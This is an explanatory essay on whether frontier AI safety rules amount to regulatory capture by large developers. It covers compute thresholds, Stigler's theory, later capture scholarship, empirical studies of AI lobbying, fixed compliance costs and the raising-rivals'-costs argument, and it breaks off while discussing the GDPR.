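# Regulatory capture in AI policy and the case for exempting models below a threshold

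## The two claims and the words they use

Regulatory capture is industry influence that produces a policy serving the industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. In AI policy, critics mostly direct this charge at the largest developers, several of which have asked governments to regulate them. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an outline of federal legislation for the most capable AI systems. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He wrote that it would impose fixed costs "that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported both the proposal and Sacks's response in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

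Sacks's objection is one version of the capture claim, which holds that leading developers shape safety rules to entrench themselves. Much of the cost of following a safety rule does not grow with the size of the company. A firm has to write the risk report whether it has ten thousand customers or a hundred million. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff that a complex certification process would require, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder to comply. This suspicion predates the November outline. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. That October Sacks accused Anthropic of "running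 a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in a post that Pietsch (2025) quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Developers usually answer with the threshold claim, which holds that rules applied only above a set line place no burden on small firms. Amodei made this argument in an August 2026 post on X, covered by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and advantage their smaller competitors, and that many of the rules it had favored either exempted companies below a certain revenue or training budget or applied only to cutting-edge models.

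The two claims do not directly contradict each other. A company can write a threshold into a bill and still set it at a level that suits the company, so the debate soon moves from whether to have a threshold to where it should sit and what it should measure. Following that debate requires some vocabulary.

### Models, training and compute

A general-purpose model is an AI system that can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, fixing a program or explaining a blood test, whereas a spam filter does only one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, though laws define the term differently.

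A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means finding good values for these numbers. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, compare its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this across trillions of words. Further training, usually by rewarding good answers, then teaches the model to follow instructions and work through problems.

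Each adjustment is ordinary arithmetic, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One multiplication or addition of two numbers is one operation. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. It measures the total amount of work, not the computer's speed. Lawmakers use it because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts. Two values recur in the laws, 10^25 FLOP and 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times larger.

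Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI data centers in 2023, can perform at most about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. By a rough calculation, one H100 would need 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 of them, running without a fault, would need about two months. At 30,000 dollars a chip, that cluster costs 600 million dollars, not counting the servers, the network or the building. It would draw about 28 megawatts, and the electricity for the run would cost a few million dollars. Energy is therefore a small part of the bill, though finding a site with that much power is an obstacle. Newer chips do the work more cheaply, and companies can rent chips instead of buying them, but actual training runs fall well short of peak speed, and developers spend heavily on trial runs before the final one.

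Staff are the other large expense. Few people have managed training on this scale, and their employers can pay a great deal to keep them. Kahn reported in August that Anthropic's revenue was running at 65 billion dollars a year, so an incumbent can fund its next model out of sales, while a challenger has to persuade investors first.

In May 2026 Sexton counted only seven frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. The memo also cites estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the field, that at least 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26.

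Both claims depend on this scarcity. The capture claim needs a small group with a position worth defending, and without a visible gap between that group and everyone else, there is no obvious place to set a threshold. But developers can also cite the scarcity in reply. They can argue that if entering the race takes hundreds of millions of dollars, a few compliance officers add little, and chips explain the concentration better than rules do. In the August post, Amodei likewise argued that AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computation needed to train and serve powerful models. Critics answer that most challengers never train a frontier model from scratch. They build smaller models or adapt someone else's, and for a company of thirty people, a compliance department is a significant expense.

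When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, known as open weights, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, run it privately and train it further for their own purposes. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic instead keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access. An open release spares a startup the cost of the original training, though Amodei points out that running such a model still takes computing power. However, the developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, or cut off users and patch flaws as a company hosting its own model can, and users can train the safeguards out. Safety advocates therefore worry about some models well below the frontier, as VandeHei and Allen note, and that worry is hard to reconcile with the idea that every model below a threshold can safely go unregulated.

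### Four kinds of rule

"Regulation" covers duties that differ considerably in cost and force. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes rules that prevent harm from rules that respond to it, and most proposals for frontier models are preventive.

Licensing is the strictest of these. A developer may not build or release a model until a regulator approves it, much as a manufacturer may not put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration certifies it.

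Testing duties require a developer to have its model examined for particular dangers, sometimes by an independent evaluator, an outside body that tests models or audits safety practices. The burden of such a duty depends on what happens after a bad result. Earlier in 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring a qualified third party to test models above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Sacks called the idea of an AI regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licenses, and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

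Such queues could form if a model has to wait for a pass before release, but not if it may go out unless the government objects. Amodei's proposal, as the essay lists its elements, does not specify which rule would apply. If models have to wait, a slow regulator delays every developer, and a startup with eight months of cash feels the delay far more than a company with billions in revenue.

Transparency duties require a developer to publish its safety plans and report incidents, but not to get anyone's permission. Illinois has added an annual outside audit to these duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the statute. The audit covers the company's conduct, and a model could be dangerous even if its developer filed every document on time.

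Under liability, a developer may do as it likes beforehand, but it pays if its model causes harm and a court holds it responsible. The Illinois law contains little liability of this kind. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's heaviest duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company just over that line, the maximum penalty is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue.

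### The law in December 2026

The United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI. In June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. In September the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with him which, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), focuses largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits. Any federal legislation now falls to the Congress that sits in January. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier law, but only California's, which began on January 1, 2026, is in effect. According to Latham & Watkins' comparison, the New York and Illinois laws begin on January 1, 2027, although Illinois developers have until 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and submit to audits. All three laws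 use a compute threshold to decide which models count and a revenue test to decide which companies carry the heaviest duties. The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those duties cover technical documentation, copyright policies and summaries of training data, with extra cybersecurity and reporting duties for models that pose a "systemic risk" under the Act.

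### Motive, effect and merit

People who argue about these laws often treat three questions as one: why a company wants a rule, how the rule would affect competition, and whether it would protect the public.

Motive is the easiest to allege but the hardest to observe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, and asks instead whether the industry should police itself at all. A chief executive may also sincerely believe that AI is dangerous while noticing that the remedy would hurt a rival more. Evidence of motive, such as a company's record of backing rules that cost it money, is a reason to read its proposals more or less closely, but it cannot show what they would do.

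The claim about effect concerns costs and market entry. A rule can entrench incumbents even if nobody intended it to, and it can still be worth having. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which large restaurant chains probably do find easier to follow than family businesses do, and which may somewhat limit the number of restaurants. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and diners are better off with the rules. The principle applies to AI too, but the comparison is weaker on the numbers, because losing two of seven frontier developers would matter far more than losing fifty of a city's restaurants.

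A rule's merit depends on whether it makes a serious harm less likely, and by how much. It doesn't depend on who proposed the rule or on accusations of capture, which people on opposite sides make with equal confidence. Sacks has blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, with Anthropic's representatives in attendance, he said many in Washington had failed to act because they were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation".

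In October 2026, a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the same draft was too weak and might make it legally harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Hashim also saw it as a victory for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. Sacks objects to the bill's effect, while Hashim objects mainly to its merit. Both could be right, because a bill can cover too many companies while requiring too little of the few that matter most.

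## What regulatory capture means, and which kind studies find

Sacks and Hashim attacked the same draft bill for opposite reasons, and their complaints correspond to two kinds of capture. In capture by strict rules, established firms obtain requirements that keep challengers out of the market. In capture by weak rules, firms obtain requirements that are easy to meet, or persuade the government to impose none. Accusations of capture in the AI debate usually concern strict rules, as did the original theory.

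### Why an industry would want regulation

The theory comes from the economist George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries seek rules that raise their profits, and political parties supply those rules in exchange for votes and money. He wrote that people at the time saw regulation either as protection for the public or as the product of political forces too irregular to explain. His best-known line is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers have associated it with him ever since.

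A government can compel people, which even the largest company cannot do. Stigler listed four ways an industry might use that power. It can ask for a subsidy, or ask the state to keep new firms out. It can seek measures against substitutes for its product or in favor of things people buy with it. Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. Finally, it can ask the state to fix prices so that its members cannot undercut one another.

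Of these favors, cash has the drawback of attracting newcomers. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited American oil imports. By his figures, it cost the public $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the industry just as well. He argued that refiners preferred the quotas because they would have had to share a subsidy with every company that later entered refining. He also proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling despite more than 5,000 applications a year.

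Voters outnumber refiners and could in principle stop this, and Stigler's explanation of why they don't is the core of the theory. Divided among some 200 million Americans, $5 billion comes to about $25 each. The time a voter needed to learn how the quotas worked would have been worth more than that, and one vote rarely decides an election, let alone one about oil quotas. Heavy users of a product strongly influence what shops stock, but in an election everyone votes at once, every few years, on all subjects together. A refiner stood to gain millions and could afford to hire people to work only on the quotas. So a politician who refuses favors to ten industries earns little gratitude from the public and faces ten groups determined to elect someone else.

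The industry still has to organize itself to seek favorable laws. Every firm benefits from such a law whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each is tempted to let the others pay. A few large firms can overcome that temptation more easily than thousands of small ones, and Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry would put more resources into seeking legislation. By this reasoning, frontier AI is a plausible candidate for capture, since it has only a handful of leading companies while AI policy affects hundreds of millions of people.

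Other parts of the theory fit the usual accusation less well. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. A clause that exempts small AI companies could therefore result from those companies' lobbying as easily as from a large developer's restraint or cunning.

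Industries also use rules against rivals in other trades. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana set a 7,000-pound load limit for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, and a 14,000-pound limit for those that served only one. Comparing states, Stigler found looser weight limits where farms had more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads hauled freight over longer distances and so had less to fear from trucks. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the point to AI, arguing that the technology threatens the interests of schools, universities, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies, and that a central AI regulator would hear from them as well as from developers.

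Stigler claimed more in his famous sentence than his evidence supported. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations obtained licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A critic writing in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary called the sentence the prime example of Stigler's overclaiming. His method was also a problem. Stigler later wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Carpenter and Moss (2014) quote this remark critically in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. By that reasoning, whoever gained from a rule must have sought it. But every rule moves money from some people to others, as the economist Roger Noll objected, so anyone who looks for winners will find them.

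### From strict rules to weak ones

Later scholars widened the idea. *Regulatory Capture*, a review by Dal Bó (2006), distinguishes a narrow sense of the term, in which a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that oversees it, from a broad one, in which special interests influence state action of any kind.

Dal Bó also reviewed models of how influence works inside an agency. The standard one has three parties. A power company knows its true costs, the agency can sometimes discover them, and the legislature depends on the agency to report them. If the costs are low, the agency's silence lets the company keep charging high prices, and the company can repay the favor by hiring an official later. In this model, the company profits because the agency fails to apply an existing rule, not because anyone has written a strict one.

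Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for firms' efforts to escape regulation or have it removed. In the book's *Conclusion*, they judge that this is probably now considerably more common than the pursuit of entry barriers, because much regulation since the 1970s has concerned health, safety and the environment, and fewer agencies than before oversee a single industry, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who contributed to the book, accepted that history but concluded that the word "capture" was no longer useful, since firms now mostly want to weaken regulation rather than control it. Moss and Carpenter kept the word and broadened it. Posner's usage would exclude a company's successful lobbying against a safety bill.

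The broader meaning has a demanding standard of proof. Carpenter and Moss say capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture must first define the public interest in a way that others could show to be mistaken. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest toward the industry's, that the industry intended this, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

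Few popular examples of regulatory capture are well supported by evidence. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and scholars have long described this as a favor to the existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker reviewed the record and found no evidence that broadcasters had improperly influenced the decision. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported it. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board is probably the closest to a fully demonstrated case of capture, but they have doubts about the evidence even there.

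Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest version, a captured rule is still worth having if its benefits to the public exceed its costs plus whatever the industry's influence takes away. Suppose a testing rule would prevent $100 million of harm a year and costs $40 million. If lobbying has cut that benefit by $30 million, the public still gains $30 million, and lawmakers should repair the rule. If lobbying has cut it by $80 million, the public loses $20 million, and lawmakers should repeal the rule or start again. Carpenter and Moss call the first case weak capture and the second strong capture. The terms don't refer to how strict the rules are. They suspect that strong capture is rare, so they object to answering every allegation of capture with a call to deregulate.

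### Lobbying, rent-seeking and advice

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) condenses this literature into a two-part test for AI policy. An outcome counts as regulatory capture only if it is against the public interest and industry influence on policymakers caused it. The test therefore excludes bad policies that industry didn't influence, as well as successful influence that leaves the public no worse off.

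By this test, lobbying is one means of capture, but companies also lobby for good rules. Rent-seeking means trying to get richer through government policy without producing anything new. A steel maker that asks for a tariff is rent-seeking even if the government refuses, but capture requires success. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* does.

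Expert advice can be hard to separate from capture. AI developers know things about their models that officials cannot learn elsewhere, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable. In Carpenter and Moss's book, Nolan McCarty models regulators who depend on businesses for specialist information. In his model, regulators' decisions can tilt toward the industry even when they sincerely pursue the public interest, and those decisions may still serve the public better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. James Kwak describes a worse situation, cultural capture, in which officials absorb an industry's outlook so thoroughly that they believe advancing its agenda serves the public. An outsider would struggle to tell the two situations apart. A former congressional staffer told Wei about a hearing where former senior officials hired by a cryptocurrency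 exchange gave Congress useful expertise mixed with points that suited the company.

Rules that benefit an industry can also have public-spirited supporters. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described coalitions of "bootleggers and Baptists", named after supporters of American laws that banned Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they removed legal competition for one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers profited without having to argue for it in public. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists. By that comparison, the bootleggers are any companies that would profit from safety rules.

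Yandle's analogy explains how people with incompatible motives can support the same law, but not whether the law is bad. The Sunday ban may have reduced drinking or only changed where people bought their liquor, and we can't tell which from who supported it. Under the two-part test, such a coalition counts as capture only if its commercial members moved policy in a direction that left the public worse off.

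### The test applied to four cases

Suppose a large developer lobbies for a rule that every frontier company must report serious incidents, and the reports then prevent accidents. This is not capture, because the rule serves the public, even if the developer also hoped to inconvenience a rival. A harder case is a useful rule that the developer's lobbying has made needlessly expensive for small firms. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. Lawmakers would do better to remove the needless expense than to repeal the whole rule.

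If the developer instead lobbies until the same reporting rule requires nothing, this is capture, provided that the rule would have done some good, since Wei and colleagues explicitly include companies that weaken regulation. A company that defeats a useless or harmful bill helps the public, so anyone who calls the defeat capture has to show first that the bill would have done some good.

A rule can also hurt small firms even if no firm asked for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but its compliance costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. Unless larger companies worked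 for these results, these cases fail the second part of the test. Carpenter and Moss warn that an industry can gain from a rule by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or as a by-product of something that helps the public. Even without capture, an exemption may be the right remedy for the loss of competition.

Large firms may nevertheless come to value a costly rule they never asked for. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that textile companies stopped seeking changes to federal limits on cotton dust because they had already paid to comply and new competitors would have to do the same. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also survive through inertia or public support.

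Finally, people allege capture before any rule exists. When Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of pursuing a capture strategy, the United States had no federal frontier AI law to capture. Such an accusation can at most be about an attempt or a predicted result. Wei and colleagues caution that these claims can be premature during a debate, and they question the sincerity of some companies that make them. But the absence of a rule can be what an industry wanted, which was Governor Pritzker's complaint about Washington. His accusation is not premature in the same way, but to prove it he would have to identify a federal rule that would have served the public and show that industry stopped it.

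### What studies of AI policy have found

Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande studied which outcomes specialists feared and how companies pursued them. In January and February 2024, Wei conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei asked about the proper goals of regulation and the aims of the companies, then presented a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most. Gabrieli and Deshpande coded the transcripts independently.

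Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies set the agenda when they influence which problems officials consider and in what terms, for example by presenting regulation as a handicap in a race with China or by offering their own voluntary safety policies as the model for a law. Advocacy, which includes private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews. Ten interviews touched on academic capture, which arises because university researchers depend on companies for money and computing power. Nine interviewees mentioned information management, which usually meant withholding details about a model or its training data.

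Most of the interviewees feared that this influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them played the idea down. One argued that developers were not seeking regulatory barriers because they had yet to build a successful business. That reason no longer holds, given what Anthropic now earns. The other, an economist at a think tank, considered such barriers irrelevant next to billion-dollar training runs, but that does not account for challengers who build smaller models. The former congressional staffer did suspect that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend more.

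Most interviewees did not think American policy was already captured. They also disagreed about which goals capture would divert policy from. They named 14 goals for regulation, and only preventing harm, which came up in 15 interviews, had anything close to general support.

The sample was small and not random. It excluded the developers' current employees, who were best placed to describe a rival's motives. Interviewees chose among mechanisms that Wei had just shown them, which may have prompted some answers. Most importantly, no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI, so the interviews record what well-informed people feared in early 2024. Researchers can now examine the actual outcomes of the frontier laws that followed.

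Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five groups, including lobbying, the revolving door (officials and company staff exchanging jobs), funding research and disregarding existing laws. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 picked at random from a collection gathered by the team's own experts and 75 taken from Reuters coverage around the EU AI Act negotiations and the global AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. Two people read each article and marked the mechanisms they saw, and the team recorded 249 instances. The AI Accountability Lab's summary, which has the same title, describes these as "249 cases fitting capture patterns".

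Such a count cannot show how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure its extent. It covers only what journalists reported, and the results depended heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles. Before discussing their choices, the two readers marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common in 35.

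The larger difficulty is that a mechanism meets only half of the two-part test. An article may report that a minister met privately with a chief executive when no one knows whether the meeting changed a policy, or whether the change was bad. Some of the 27 mechanisms are not attempts to influence rules. A company that ignores copyright law, for example, is breaking an existing rule.

The study is more informative about the arguments that accompany corporate influence. Birhane and colleagues identified 11 recurring justifications in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15). All 11 favor fewer rules, later rules or voluntary ones. That matches what Wei's interviewees feared, but partly because of the study's method. The people reading the articles for the study were looking for arguments that excuse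 corporate influence, and would probably not have counted a company's plea for strict safety law as one.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments that companies and others send to American agencies about proposed rules. One theory, known as information capture, holds that well-funded companies prevail by submitting more technical material than anyone else can match. The team collected 2,664 substantial responses to 40 AI-related requests for comment from 10 federal agencies. They used a language model to extract the citations, checked its output against thousands of passages they had marked by hand, and compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

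Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In documents of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. When businesses cited their own research, 64 percent of the papers were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

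Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture, but they note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. Companies may also leave the documentation to their trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study did not trace whether any comment changed a rule. A citation count could also miss the most valuable thing a developer can offer an official, a description of its own system that no published source contains.

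Other writers have argued about how vulnerable AI policy is to capture without trying to measure it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's reasoning to technology law, arguing that badly designed restrictions concentrate their benefits on incumbents and spread their costs over everybody else, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rather have courts apply general law, such as fraud and negligence law, than have legislatures write rules for each new technology. Dickinson reports that Metcalf (2025) also considers AI prone to capture.

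According to Tran and colleagues, Yew and Judge (2025) see the opposite danger, that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies. A developer's warnings about its own technology might therefore lead to rules that only incumbents can afford, as Dickinson's reasoning would suggest, or to promises that nobody can enforce. The case against strict rules also depends on the claim that complying with a safety rule costs a challenger proportionally more than it costs an incumbent, which the interviews, news articles and comments were not designed to check.

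## How safety rules can favour large developers

The argument that safety rules entrench large AI developers has five premises:

1. Most of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, so it does not grow with the size of the company.
2. Challengers have to bear that cost as well as incumbents.
3. Incumbents know this and seek such rules for that reason.
4. Lawmakers grant them.
5. The public loses more from weaker competition than it gains in safety.

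Critics who make the argument rarely set out all five. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller wrote that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford independent testing, that a ten-person startup could not staff a complex compliance program, and that suppressing open models would push businesses into buying from large developers. He compared this to brand-name drug companies designing the approval process for generic drugs. Miller did not estimate what any of these rules would cost.

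Whether lawmakers grant such requests and whether the public ends up worse off vary from law to law. The premises about cost and motive are general enough to check against economic theory and the history of other industries.

### Fixed costs

Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $2 million a year for lawyers, a security specialist, an outside evaluator and the time engineers spend answering their questions. A firm with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 40 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $5 billion would spend 0.04 percent. If the small firm raised its prices to cover the expense, its customers could move to the large one, which could cover the same expense with almost no increase.

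Official estimates sometimes assume that compliance costs every firm the same amount. California's economists estimated the cost of a risk assessment for businesses that use automated systems in decisions about matters such as housing and jobs. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, they talked to people in the industry and settled on 120 hours per firm for the first year, at an average wage of $56.40 an hour, which comes to $6,768 regardless of the firm's size. This is a simplification, since a bank with forty automated systems would presumably need more hours than a landlord with one.

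Estimates for the EU AI Act are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites figures of up to €400,000 for some systems and up to 17 percent of development costs. According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), the 17 percent figure dates from 2021, three years before the Act became law. The argument that compliance costs entrench large developers depends on those costs being fixed. A flat €400,000 would take 40 percent of a €1 million budget but a negligible share of Google's, whereas a cost of 17 percent of every firm's budget would leave large and small firms in roughly the same relative position.

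Only some compliance costs are fixed. Writing a safety plan takes about the same effort for any company, but testing costs rise with the number of models, and a developer with hundreds of millions of users will have more incidents to investigate. Total costs probably still grow more slowly than revenue, so compliance tends to take a larger share of small firms' revenue. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* argues that developers will have to check compliance with software because people cannot keep up with fast-changing systems. Small firms' disadvantage would shrink if they could buy such software cheaply, but if each developer had to build its own, the software would be another fixed cost.

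### Raising rivals' costs

A safety rule raises an incumbent's costs too, but the incumbent can still gain if its competitors' costs rise more than its own. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed when this strategy works. Antitrust law had concentrated on predatory pricing, in which a company sells cheaply until its rivals leave and then tries to recover its losses by charging more. That strategy requires losses now in return for uncertain profits later. Raising rivals' costs pays off immediately, even if no rival goes bankrupt, because the rivals cut their output and the incumbent can then raise its price or take over the sales they lose.

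Salop and Scheffman listed government regulations and product standards among the ways a company can raise its rivals' costs, and noted that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the incumbent almost nothing. The incumbent can gain even when its own costs rise. In an American mining case, an industry-wide wage contract raised everyone's labor costs, but it hurt the smaller companies more because they relied more on labor and the dominant ones more on machinery.

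The condition for a gain is that the market price rises by more than the incumbent's average cost, at the quantity the incumbent already sells. Multiplying both by that quantity gives:

price rise × units sold > the incumbent's added cost

Suppose a rule adds 50 to the costs of an incumbent that sells 100 units. If it still sells 100 units, it is no worse off when the price rises by 0.50 and 50 better off when the price rises by 1. It may do better still by changing how much it sells, so any rise above 0.50 guarantees a gain, and a smaller rise may also produce one.

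How much the price rises depends partly on how customers respond to it. Suppose a rule adds a dollar to what it costs the smaller firms to supply one more unit. If customers will buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by the full dollar. If they would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price doesn't rise at all, and the incumbent has to absorb whatever the rule costs it.

This theory fits poorly with the premise that compliance costs are fixed. In Salop and Scheffman's model, the smaller firms cut their output because each additional unit has become more expensive to supply. An annual safety report costs the same however many customers a challenger serves, so it gives the challenger no reason to turn any away. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, point out that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost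 raises prices mainly by driving some challengers out of the market or deterring others from entering. If every challenger pays its $2 million and stays, the incumbent has also spent $2 million and gained nothing.

If some challengers do leave, the incumbent, with $5 billion in sales, could recover the $2 million by raising prices 0.04 percent. But prices might not rise even that much if a few firms earning $5 million each disappeared while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept undercutting one another. The incumbent would gain more from stopping a small firm that was going to become a serious competitor, but nobody can reliably identify that firm in advance.

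A large developer's gain from safety rules also depends on whether its challengers bear the cost of complying. If they were exempt, the large developer would have the expense without a price rise to cover it.

### Delay, tests, liability and investors

Safety rules can delay a company's releases as well as raise its costs. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a 2026 paper on national AI capability, observes that any fixed level of capability quickly becomes cheap. A model held for three months awaiting clearance therefore reaches customers when comparable models cost less, which adds to the strain on a startup already short of cash. But if only the most capable models have to wait, the delay can hurt the leading developer by giving the companies behind it longer to catch up.

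Incumbents can also influence the tests, because officials deciding which dangers to test for and what counts as a pass will naturally consult the companies that already run such tests. A standard modeled on what an incumbent already does, which the former congressional staffer suspected large companies might want, easily meets Salop and Scheffman's condition. A commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon noted that the leading developers, with the possible exception of xAI, were already voluntarily doing nearly everything the main American safety bills of 2025 asked for. But a rule that adds so little to incumbents' costs also does little to improve their safety immediately. Its main benefit is to stop them from abandoning the practice later.

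Liability is a problem for developers of open-weight models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered harm from modified versions of a model as well as the original and required an annual outside audit, according to the California Legislature's summary. Developers would also have had to build in a way to shut the model down, according to a California Assembly analysis. A developer that has published its weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so it could face liability for harm it had no means of stopping.

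The bill would not have bound a small startup directly, because its threshold was $100 million in training costs, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes. It would have affected the startup through its suppliers. If Meta, say, had stopped publishing weights to avoid the legal risk, companies that built on Meta's models would have had to pay an incumbent for every use instead. This is closer to Salop and Scheffman's model than paperwork is, because the startup's costs would rise with each customer it served. Miller's warning about businesses having to buy from Anthropic is strongest on this point, although it assumes that developers would respond to liability by withholding their models.

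Investors may also avoid young companies that face legal risk. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum is €200 million for a firm earning €5 billion a year, but €20 million, or four years' revenue, for a firm earning €5 million. Regulators can impose far less, but an investor in the smaller firm has to consider the possibility of the maximum fine. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites research showing that venture capital investment in EU technology firms fell around the time the GDPR took effect.

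### What happened under the GDPR

The GDPR is a useful case for economists because it applied to firms of every size and enforcement began on a single day, May 25, 2018. Johnson and colleagues studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, video hosting and visitor statistics. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and used software to record which outside vendors each page contacted.

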